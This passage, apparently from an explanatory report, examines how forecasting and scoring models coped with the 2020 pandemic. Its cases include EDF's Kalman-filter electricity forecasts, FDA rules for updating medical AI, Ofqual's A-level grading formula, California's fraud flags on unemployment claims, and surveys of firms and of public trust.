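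EDF's main forecasting tool is a generalized additive model, which adds up separate effects. One curve shows how demand varies with temperature, for example, and another how it varies through the year. The model also includes demand on the previous day and in the previous week. The researchers built a separate model for each half-hour of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019.

They then adapted the models with a Kalman filter, a method for revising estimates as observations arrive. It works as follows:

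1. Keep the shape of each curve, but multiply its effect by an adjustable coefficient.
2. Add up the adjusted effects to forecast demand.
3. When the actual figure arrives, subtract the forecast from it to get the error.
4. Move each coefficient by a fraction of that error, then return to step 2.

The fraction depends on how uncertain the coefficients are. For a model with one coefficient and an effect equal to 1, the formulas are:

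new coefficient = old coefficient + K × error

K = P ÷ (P + σ²)

P is the uncertainty about the coefficient (its variance), and σ² is the ordinary random variation in demand. Suppose the model forecasts 60 gigawatts and demand drops to 50. If P is a ninth of σ², K is 0.1 and the next forecast is 59. If P equals σ², K is 0.5 and the next forecast is 55. But with K at 0.5, a one-day fluke of 10 gigawatts would also move the next forecast by 5.

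Each observation reduces P, so a filter that assumes constant coefficients responds less and less to new data. To keep it responsive, the researchers added a little uncertainty after every step, which lets the coefficients drift. In another version, they also added a large amount once, at the start of the lockdown, so that the filter would give less weight to earlier data. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

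| Method | 1 September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Refit with more weight on recent data | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter, constant coefficients | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, drifting coefficients | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same with a break at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
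| Weighted mix of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The fixed model's error more than tripled in the first month. The filter with a break eliminated about three-fifths of that increase. The filter with constant coefficients barely helped, because each new day of data hardly changed it after years of earlier data.

Giving recent data extra weight helped here, unlike in Munich, because the recent data included the lockdown. This method still adapted more slowly than the filter with a break. The researchers had chosen how fast the weights should shrink by testing on an ordinary year, when there is little reason to discount older data quickly.

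The combined forecast owed much of its success in the first month to a crude forecast that treated every day as a Saturday. Alone, the Saturday forecast had an error of 6.09%, worse than the fixed model. But it was too low while the others were too high, so adding it cut the combined error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

The half-hour models were easier to adapt than a hospital's because feedback came faster. Each one received a new actual value every day, whereas Northwell had to wait 28 days to learn a patient's outcome. The meter readings were also complete, unlike many medical records from 2020. The filter had only about ten coefficients to adjust, so even a few weeks of data helped considerably.

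The published errors are probably lower than a live forecaster's would have been, because the researchers used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts. They also set the date of the break by hand, which was reasonable for an announced government lockdown but would not suit a gradual change in habits, which has no such date. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) later applied the same kind of filter to French demand during the 2022 energy crisis.

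### The risks of updating quickly

A model that adapts quickly can learn a pattern that soon disappears. Italy locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues adjusted the French model by the changes in Italian electricity demand. On the first two days of the French lockdown, this gave an error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the unadjusted model. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the forecast based on Italy had an error of 6.09%, almost twice that of the unadjusted model.

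People can overreact too. De Vilmarest and Goude's *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) describes their winning entry in a contest to forecast electricity demand day by day in January and February 2021, for an undisclosed place that used about 1.1 gigawatts. They kept changing their procedure during the contest, and on one day relied on a single forecast because it had done best the week before. Their average error was 10.84 megawatts, but it would have been 10.51 if they had kept their first procedure.

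Their later comparison shows how much the adaptation settings matter. Adaptation halved the error of a simple linear model, from 22.8 to 11.2 megawatts. But it more than doubled the error of a small neural network, from 16.7 to 35.4 megawatts, with a filter that assumed a break in March 2020 and constant coefficients afterwards. That assumption was badly out of date by 2021.

Recent labels can also be wrong or incomplete. The first version of Northwell's survival calculator used patients discharged by a certain date, which Levy and colleagues acknowledge favoured people with short stays. They corrected this by selecting patients by admission date and following everyone for 28 days. But waiting a few weeks won't recover diagnoses that are missing because people postponed care.

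If extra care has saved many of the patients a model flagged, retraining may also lead the model to rate similar patients as low-risk and stop flagging them.

### US rules on updating medical AI

A hospital that installs an updated model also needs to know that the new version isn't worse than the old one. In the United States, manufacturers generally have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If every round of retraining required a new application, frequent updates would be impractical.

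US law now allows the FDA to authorise planned changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan that the manufacturer submits with its application to market the device. *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, explains that these plans are optional, and that a manufacturer who follows an authorised plan does not need a new application for each change it covers. The FDA issued guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August version also sets out when a change still requires a new application.

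According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), details these methods. The manufacturer should state what will trigger retraining, such as a set amount of new data or observed drift, and how newer data will supplement or replace older data. It should keep the test data separate from the training data, and compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must not release that change under the plan.

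A manufacturer could describe Northwell's method in these terms, with the 3-point gap as the trigger and recalibration as the planned change. The agency will also consider updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit the extent of these updates.

The plans are less suited to unforeseen changes. The agency recommends including only a limited number of specific changes. A manufacturer could plan to recalibrate a survival model when death rates change, but a plan written in 2019 would not have included COVID-19 vaccination as an input. Every change must also keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer normally could not use a plan to adapt a tool for one disease to another.

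The requirement for separate test data is also hardest to meet when an update is most urgent. On day 30, the hypothetical hospital above had known outcomes for 20 patients admitted since the change, about two of whom would have died. The manufacturer would have to divide those 20 patients' data between retraining the model and testing it.

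## Official reviews of emergency scoring of exam results and benefit claims

Retraining a model requires recent outcomes, but schools in England had no exam results in the summer of 2020 because the government had cancelled the exams. The exams regulator, Ofqual, still had to produce grades. In California, officials could not tell which of millions of unemployment benefit claims were fraudulent. Officials in both places used a scoring system to make decisions about individuals, and official bodies later reviewed the results.

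### How Ofqual calculated A-level grades

Students in England usually take A-levels at 18, and universities choose applicants partly by their grades, which run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. After the government cancelled the exams on 18 March 2020, Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have got and for a ranking of the students in each subject. A formula then set how many of each grade a school would receive, and students got those grades in order of their ranking.

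The formula was not machine learning. It consisted of past averages, a look-up table and some rules that Ofqual's staff chose. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the steps, which in simplified form are:

1. Take the school's results in the subject over the previous three years.
2. From national records, find how A-level grades relate to results in GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. In Ofqual's example, 36% of the top tenth of students by GCSE results got an A*, but only 9% of the next tenth did.
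3. Use that table to predict grades for the school's past students, and again for its 2020 students.
4. Adjust the school's past results by the difference between the two predictions.
5. Hand out the resulting grades in the teachers' order.
6. Move the grade boundaries nationally until the subject's overall results match a national prediction. Students closest to a boundary change grade first.

The formula for step 4, applied to the share of students with each grade or better, is:

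new share = past share + r × (prediction for 2020 students − prediction for past students)

Here r is the share of students with GCSE results on file, in whichever group has the lower share. If few students have records, the adjustment is small.

Suppose a school's 2020 chemistry class has 20 students, 16 of them with GCSE records, and the school had 60 chemistry students in the previous three years, 54 of them with records. Then r is 0.8. Suppose also that the 2020 class has somewhat better GCSE results than the earlier students.

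| Grade or better | Past results | Prediction for past students | Prediction for 2020 students | New share | Students, by the formula | Students, by the teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 5% | 7% | 7% | 1 | 2 |
| A | 20% | 22% | 27% | 24% | 5 | 7 |
| B | 45% | 48% | 58% | 53% | 11 | 13 |
| C | 75% | 76% | 81% | 79% | 16 | 17 |
| D | 90% | 92% | 94% | 92% | 18 | 20 |
| E | 95% | 97% | 98% | 96% | 19 | 20 |

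If step 6 changes nothing, eight of the 20 students get a lower grade than their teachers gave them. Seven of them drop by one grade. The lowest-ranked student drops from a D to a U, mainly because three of the school's 60 past students failed. Only one student can get an A*, however good the second-ranked student is.

The national results resemble those of the invented class, in which 40% of grades fall and 95% stay within one grade. Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review* reports that the process lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by one or more grades. Ofqual instead stressed that 96.4% of calculated grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it, but a university place can depend on a single grade.

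### Small classes

Past results are a poor guide for a small class. In a class of four, one student makes up 25% of the results. Ofqual therefore relied more on teachers' grades when numbers were low, and measured class size with an average that stays close to the smaller of two figures:

size = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ students this year + 0.5 ÷ past students)

Teachers' grades stood when the size was below 5, and their weight fell steadily between 5 and 15, above which only the formula counted. A class of six with 18 past students had a size of 9, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 60% and the formula 40%. The chemistry class had a size of 30, so its teachers' grades had no weight.

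This was statistically sensible, but two students given the same grade by their teachers could get different results because one had more classmates. Based on 2019 entries, the rule would affect about a fifth of A-level entries. Ofqual expected teachers' grades to be generous, and in one simulation the rule raised the share of A* grades by 12.6 percentage points in Russian and 5.9 in German. Ofqual considered offsetting this advantage by lowering grades in larger classes, but decided that this would be unfair to those students.

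### Ofqual's defence and the withdrawal

Ofqual had a strong argument against simply using the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day, but every year some students have a bad day. Schools also differed in how generous they were, and Ofqual had no time to train teachers to a common standard, so students with strict teachers would have lost out.

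The evidence that the formula was accurate is weaker. Ofqual tested it on 2019 results, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject, and found that in 51 of 55 subjects it put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result. Ofqual also compared the rate of exact matches with how often ordinary examiners agree with a senior examiner, and found similar ranges. But in these tests Ofqual assumed that students were ranked correctly. In 2020 the rankings came from teachers, and nobody could check them against an exam.

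Ofqual said the formula's errors were unbiased, meaning that they did not favour any kind of school or student overall. But for some students, the direction of the error was easy to predict. For example, an outstanding student at a school that had never had an A* was likely to get too low a grade.

Students received their calculated grades on 13 August 2020. The regulators had dropped the models by 18 August, when AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020) appeared. The Royal Statistical Society, which had asked for a review, later attributed the reversal to "significant inconsistencies" in the results (*RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review*, 2021). According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), each student in England received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The grade inflation Ofqual had warned about therefore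 occurred in full.

Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that the grades teachers assigned rose most at schools with weaker past results. Ofqual explains that these schools had more room to move up. The same pattern would appear if some of their students really were better than those in earlier years, and without exams the two explanations can't be told apart.

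### What the statistics regulator found

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, reviewed the exam grading models used in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The four models differed in design, but all failed to win public confidence. Its review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), concludes that the teams that developed the models acted with integrity and that their task was always going to be extremely difficult. It also finds that the teams placed great confidence in a model's ability to predict a single grade for each person, did not fully explain the model's limits, and had too few outside experts examine the method.

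Before results day, staff mostly checked the models' output in aggregate. Few people looked at cases where the calculated grade was far from the teacher's, although the reviewers thought complaints about such cases were predictable. The regulators' own analyses showed that gaps between richer and poorer students had not widened. Many people still believed that the models had penalised poorer students, and the reviewers consider this belief a key cause of the anger. The analyses don't fully refute the complaint, because the average gap can stay the same even if a strong student at a weak school gets too low a grade.

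The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020) did not examine individual students' results or whether ministers should have chosen another way to award grades. It is good evidence about how the regulators worked, but it doesn't show how many students got the wrong grade.

The episode shaped opinion of algorithms in general because few people distinguish a formula from AI when it decides their future. The reviewers note that even officials and experts use "statistical model", "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" interchangeably, and the reviewers' lessons cover all three. In January 2021 the education secretary promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms" that year. The reviewers feared that public bodies would now avoid useful models, but this fear is not a measurement of public opinion, for which polls are better evidence.

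### Unemployment claims in California

About 40,000 Californians claim unemployment benefits in a normal week. In the first two months of the pandemic, the weekly average was 500,000, according to *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser. The Employment Development Department, which pays the benefits, also had to run a new federal program for self-employed people, who had no employer to confirm their earnings. They could claim for past weeks, so a fraudster's first payment could be several thousand dollars.

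California's Employment Development Department (EDD) paid out $111 billion in benefits from March to December 2020. The California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021) found that $10.4 billion of this went to claims the department later considered possibly fraudulent because it could not confirm the claimants' identities. The auditor acknowledged that some of these claims may have been genuine.

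In December 2020 the department hired Pondera, a Thomson Reuters company, to check nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud. Pondera gave the claims fraud scores, and the department used them to stop payment on 1.1 million claims without warning the claimants. ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*, an early news report, gave a higher number and said that many people lost access on New Year's Eve. The Legislative Analyst's report doesn't explain how Pondera calculated the scores. The department's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities* (2021) mentions checking claims against Thomson Reuters databases, which could involve machine learning or only fixed rules.

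To restart payments, claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me, a service whose software compares a photo or video of their face with an identity document. At least 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims were legitimate, so at most 45% of the flags were correct. The share could be much lower, because Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) describes the 600,000 as workers who logged in to unfreeze their accounts. The others may include genuine claimants who gave up, or who had already used up their benefits and had no reason to log in.

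Under the department's older method, staff examined claims whose details did not match its records, and they found one fraud for every 500 claims flagged. Pondera's flags may have been right far more often, though they covered a different set of claims. The reports give no count of the frauds Pondera missed, so its true positive rate is unknown.

The legitimate claimants waited several weeks for their payments to be restored. The state scheme's average benefit is about $330 a week, so a four-week wait would have left someone on that amount without about $1,300. The Legislative Analyst's Office argued in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) that the department could have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped paying. If the other 500,000 claims were all fraudulent and still active, paying them for another month at the same rate would have cost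 about $700 million. The department could have weighed that cost against the harm to genuine claimants before it acted.

### Aims, errors and appeals

Dataset shift was not the main cause of either failure. Ofqual's formula worked roughly as its designers intended. It kept the national pattern of grades close to that of earlier years, as ministers had asked, but students wanted grades that reflected their own work. In California, fraud had become more common and many claims lacked payroll records, which would make any score less reliable. But even if 90% of the flags had been correct, the department would still have cut off 110,000 legitimate claims without notice.

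When a system makes many errors that harm individuals, people need a quick way to get them corrected. The UK regulators expected appeals to correct wrong grades, but universities were settling places on results day, so a successful appeal could come too late. Ofqual's other remedy, an autumn exam, came even later.

Californians whose claims the department refused could ask it to review the decision, and some cases then went to a separate appeals board (CalMatters, 2023). At one point in the pandemic, fewer than 1% of callers reached the department's staff. During the same period it disqualified 3.4 million claims, mostly over identity documents that claimants had not sent or staff had not processed, while each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 of these claimants appealed, and the board overturned the decision in 78% of cases, or about 156,000. As with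 appeals against video removals, that rate can't be applied to the people who never appealed.

Official reviewers could obtain internal documents and complete counts, which the company accounts of 2020 rarely offered. But they could not determine outcomes that nobody had recorded, such as the grades students would have earned in an exam. Their conclusions also depended on what they were asked to examine. In January 2021, weeks after the mass suspension, California's auditor criticised the department for stopping too few suspicious payments, and a year later the Legislative Analyst criticised it for stopping too many legitimate ones. Both found that the department had used its anti-fraud tools without properly assessing how well they worked.

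## Surveys of firms and of public trust

Surveys put the same questions to many organisations or people at once, though researchers then depend on the respondents' own account of what happened.

### UK banks in August 2020

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked the banks it supervises how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports the answers of 26 banks, 17 British and nine foreign. The Bank left out the replies of six insurers because they were too few to represent their industry. Participation was voluntary, but all the largest banks replied, and the 26 held about 88% of UK bank assets.

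Nine of the 26 banks (about 35%) said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their models. The other 17 saw either no change or an improvement. Each bank counted once, so the nine could include both a bank with one faulty model out of 200 and a bank with 50 out of 60. A follow-up post, the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), acknowledges that the survey distinguished only between small and large effects and did not measure what they cost the banks.

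Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was the sudden change in the economy, including rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers put off payments). They add that traditional models also needed recalibration, so the problem was not limited to machine learning. Burkhardt, Fernandez Naveira and colleagues (2020) describe one way this happened in *Leadership’s role in fixing the analytics models that COVID-19 broke*, an article by McKinsey consultants. More people normally miss loan payments when unemployment rises, but in 2020 government support kept missed payments unusually low, an example of concept drift. The consultants warned that models using the 2020 figures could become too optimistic once the support ended. A bank might therefore have reported in August that its credit model was working well and discovered problems only later.

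Despite these problems, half of the banks said machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said they had become less important. About 35% had become more willing to take on machine-learning projects. The same share reported worse model performance, but the published figures don't show whether they were the same banks.

About 35% of banks had more applications planned, but only 23% had increased the funding or staff for planned applications, and 11.5% (three banks) had cut those resources. For applications already running, 16% reported an increase in resources and about as many reported a decrease. The clearest growth was in plans for customer-facing tools, where half the banks reported a positive effect. Customer enquiries had surged, and some UK banks were also using machine learning to process applications for government-backed loans.

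### Whether heavier users had more failures

McKinsey's *Global survey* (2020) covered a wider range of companies. Between 9 and 19 June, 2,395 people around the world answered online, and 1,151 of them worked at organisations that used AI in at least one business function. Respondents whose companies used more AI were more likely to say that models had misperformed since the crisis began.

The published percentages cover "high performers", companies that credited AI with at least 20% of their 2019 operating profit. Among respondents at these companies, 32% reported misperforming models in marketing and sales, 21% in product development and 19% in service operations. Only 81 people at high performers answered a related question about investment. If about as many answered this one, the 32% represents about 26 people, and the true share could plausibly be between 23% and 43%. McKinsey gave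 no matching percentages for other companies, so the size of the difference between the two groups is unknown.

Heavier users may have had more failures because they had more models that could fail. If every model has a 10% chance of failing, a marketing department with two models has a 19% chance of at least one failure, and a department with ten has a 65% chance.

High performers may also have reported more failures because they were more likely to check for them. In the same survey, 53% of respondents at high performers said their companies tracked how well their models performed, compared with 29% of the others. If 60% of companies in both groups had a failing marketing model, and only companies that tracked performance noticed, then 32% of the high performers and 17% of the others would report a failure.

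Both explanations are probably part of the answer. Separating them would require survey data on how many models each company ran, how often staff checked them, and how many fell below a stated level of performance. Burkhardt and colleagues also claim that disruption was most common in industries that rely heavily on analytics, but they work for the same firm and offer no survey data on failures, so their article is not independent support.

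Neither survey defined what counted as a failing model. The Bank of England asked about effects on "model performance", and McKinsey asked whether models had misperformed. The veterans' risk score kept a stable AUROC while its positive predictive value fell, so two managers responsible for it could honestly have given opposite answers. Respondents also can't report failures that nobody has noticed. A manager at Pennsylvania's cancer clinics surveyed in the summer of 2020 would probably have reported no problem, although the model there was missing more of the patients who died.

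McKinsey did not state how many people it invited, so the response rate is unknown. It weighted the answers by the size of each country's economy, which corrects for having too many respondents from one country, but not for the possibility that people with a strong interest in AI were more likely to reply.

### Investment and adoption

In McKinsey's survey, 61% of high performers said their companies had increased investment in AI because of the pandemic, compared with fewer than 30% of other respondents. But overall adoption had not risen. Half of respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one function, compared with 58% in 2019, when McKinsey worded the question differently. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2021* (2021) reports that adoption grew again, and that in the first year of the pandemic AI's benefits came more from lower costs than from higher revenue.

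Tech Monitor reported that 47% of companies in another survey, of chief information officers worldwide, were speeding up their investment in "digital transformation". Harvey Nash, a recruitment consultancy, and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, ran that survey, and both could expect more business from companies that thought they were falling behind. McKinsey sells advice on AI and had a similar interest in its own results. Digital transformation can also mean buying laptops and moving files online, so the 47% figure is weak evidence about AI investment.

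The banks' answers also leave it unclear whether the pandemic sped up adoption. About a third reported having more applications in use, but in an earlier Bank of England survey, in 2019, most banks already expected to triple the number they used by 2021, so some of the growth would probably have happened without the pandemic.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government advisory body, collected 118 examples from several countries of data and AI used against COVID-19 and its effects. CDEI's *COVID-19 Repository & Public Attitudes* concludes that these efforts relied mostly on conventional data analysis, with little use of AI outside health care and vaccine research. One likely reason was the lack of training data on a new disease. The collection was not a random sample, but CDEI was looking for novel uses of AI, so it is unlikely to have missed many.

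### What the UK public thought of pandemic technology

CDEI also paid the polling company Deltapoll to run six online polls of about 2,000 adults each between June and December 2020, the first from 24 to 26 June. Before the main questions, respondents read that digital technology, "including uses of data and artificial intelligence", was already helping with public health and planning for the recovery. CDEI (2020) published the wording and the answers, some of which are shortened below.

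| Question or statement | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this technology have "the POTENTIAL to be used" against COVID-19? | 73% | – | 11% | 17% |
| Is it making the situation better or worse? | 42% | 34% | 6% | 18% |
| "I trust that the right rules and regulations are in place" | 43% | 30% | 23% | 5% |
| I feel well informed about how it has been used | 30% | 33% | 35% | 3% |
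| I would know where to raise my concerns | 25% | 26% | 44% | 5% |

The 73% is weaker support than it looks. A person can believe that technology could be used without wanting it used, and the introduction mentioned only helpful purposes. "Digital technology" also covers far more than AI, so respondents might have been thinking of a contact-tracing app or a chart of infections.

When CDEI asked for the main reason technology might not be used effectively, 37% of respondents chose people failing to use it properly and 17% chose the technology not working. Most therefore did not pick the kind of failure that hospitals and shops were having with their models, though few would have had any way of knowing about it.

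Across all six polls, trust in the rules was the strongest predictor of whether someone saw a role for technology in the pandemic. CDEI takes this as a reason to improve governance. That may be good policy, but the analysis can't show that better rules would increase support for technology, because someone who likes technology in general may be inclined both to trust the rules and to see a role for it.

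### Before and after the exam results

Students in England received their calculated grades on 13 August 2020, and the government abandoned the formula on 17 August. Many people thought this had damaged trust in algorithms generally. Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, wrote of "immeasurable harm" in Civil Service World's *Five data-ethics and AI experts on... what we can learn*. The Office for Statistics Regulation was also worried, and thought in *Securing public confidence in algorithms* that a public backlash against algorithms had become more likely, however good the algorithm.

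CDEI's polls show no sign that the August dispute had a large, lasting effect. The first three polls took place in June, in July and on 10 to 14 August, and the other three in September, October and December. In June 43% of respondents trusted the rules, as did 43% across all six polls. If the July and August results were close to June's, the average for the last three polls must have been between about 41% and 45%. CDEI's *August release* (2020) supports that assumption for July, since most answers had moved by less than the margin of error. Support for technology dipped in December, but the second lockdown, which began in November, explains this better than a dispute four months earlier.

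However, these polls could have missed a change because they asked about technology used in the response to COVID-19. A parent furious about exam grades might not have counted the grading formula as part of that response.

YouGov surveyed 2,076 adults about algorithms from 28 August to 1 September for BCS, a professional body for people who work in IT, according to Research Live's *Most UK adults do not trust algorithms*. BCS's *The public don't trust computer algorithms to make decisions about them* reports that 53% had no faith in any organisation to use algorithms when making judgements about them. Only 7% trusted their use in education. Trust was highest for the health service, at 17%.

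BCS asked these questions only after the exam results, so its figures can't show whether trust fell. Trust in the use of algorithms was 7% for education, social services and the armed forces alike, though the last two had no part in the exams. Much of the difference from CDEI's 43% is probably due to the wording, since it is easier to approve of technology that fights a virus than of a computer that judges you. Older people were the most relaxed about CDEI's examples, such as using health and phone data to decide on local lockdowns, but the most negative about algorithms in the BCS survey.

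CDEI's two polls, in late July and mid-October, were better timed. They included six of the same questions about algorithmic decisions, with two samples of over 2,000 people. According to CDEI's *Review into Bias in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), the questions were mostly about awareness of algorithms and how to complain. One was whether people would mind a machine supporting a decision about them if it was fair and accurate, but only those who already knew of such systems were asked it. If some people first heard of these systems through the exam dispute, the October group included people whom the July poll would have screened out. Their answers could change the overall result even if nobody had changed their mind.

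Trust in the 2020 A-level and GCSE grades was low. Booth's *Trust in GCSEs plummets after exams fiasco, Ofqual survey reveals* describes a YouGov survey of 3,078 people, including parents, teachers and pupils, in November and December 2020. It found that 82% agreed that A-levels in general were trusted, but only 29% agreed that the 2020 ones were. For GCSEs the shares were 75% and 27%. The figures for the exams in general were the same as in the previous survey, according to OCR's *Survey reveals changing confidence in the exam system*, so the loss of trust seems to have been limited to the 2020 results.

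Teachers' grades had replaced the lower calculated ones by the time of the survey, so the 29% may reflect distrust of the formula, of the teachers' generosity, or of any grade awarded without an exam.

### Trust, trustworthiness and use

A system is trustworthy if it works well enough for its purpose and someone corrects its mistakes, but people may trust it on little evidence of either. In June 2020, 43% of survey respondents trusted the rules on digital technology, while 30% felt well informed about how it was being used and 25% would have known where to complain.

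Nurses are right to trust a model's alerts less when more of them turn out to be false. The complaints about sepsis alerts in Michigan are good evidence that nurses found the alerts a burden, but they don't measure trust. Researchers would have needed to question the same staff more than once to learn whether the experience made nurses wary of other software, or of the same alerts when those alerts resumed.

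How much people used a technology during the pandemic is a poor measure of how much they trusted it, because they often had little choice. In CDEI's first poll, 45% of respondents had started shopping online or were doing much more of it, but many shops had been closed. Students in England could not choose another way to get a grade in August 2020, and Californians whose benefits had stopped had to use the face-matching service to restart them.

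People may also approve of a system without using it. The University of Bristol's *UK public supports usage of tracking technology and immunity passports* notes that more than two thirds of respondents in a British study said they would accept some form of tracking app, but far fewer downloaded the health service's app. Using the real app demanded more than approving of a hypothetical one, because it had to work on a person's phone and could lead to an instruction to stay at home.

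### Comparing 2020 with later years

CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022) is a regular survey that began in December 2021. In its first round, 31% agreed that the digital sector was regulated enough to protect their interests and 30% disagreed, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The 31% can't be compared directly with the 43% who trusted the rules in 2020, because the earlier question was about technology used against COVID-19 and the later one was about a whole industry. The survey also has no pre-pandemic baseline, since it began nearly two years into the pandemic.

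Surveys taken after chatbots became popular in late 2022 are hard to compare with earlier ones. Many people have since used AI knowingly for the first time, and the word now suggests something different. Someone asked about AI in 2020 might have thought of facial recognition or a self-driving car, while the same person in 2026 may think of a program that writes their emails, so the same question could measure attitudes to different things. The pandemic also reached almost everyone, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. A narrower study would have had a better chance of isolating an effect on trust, for example by following students whose grades the formula had lowered and similar students whose grades it had not changed.
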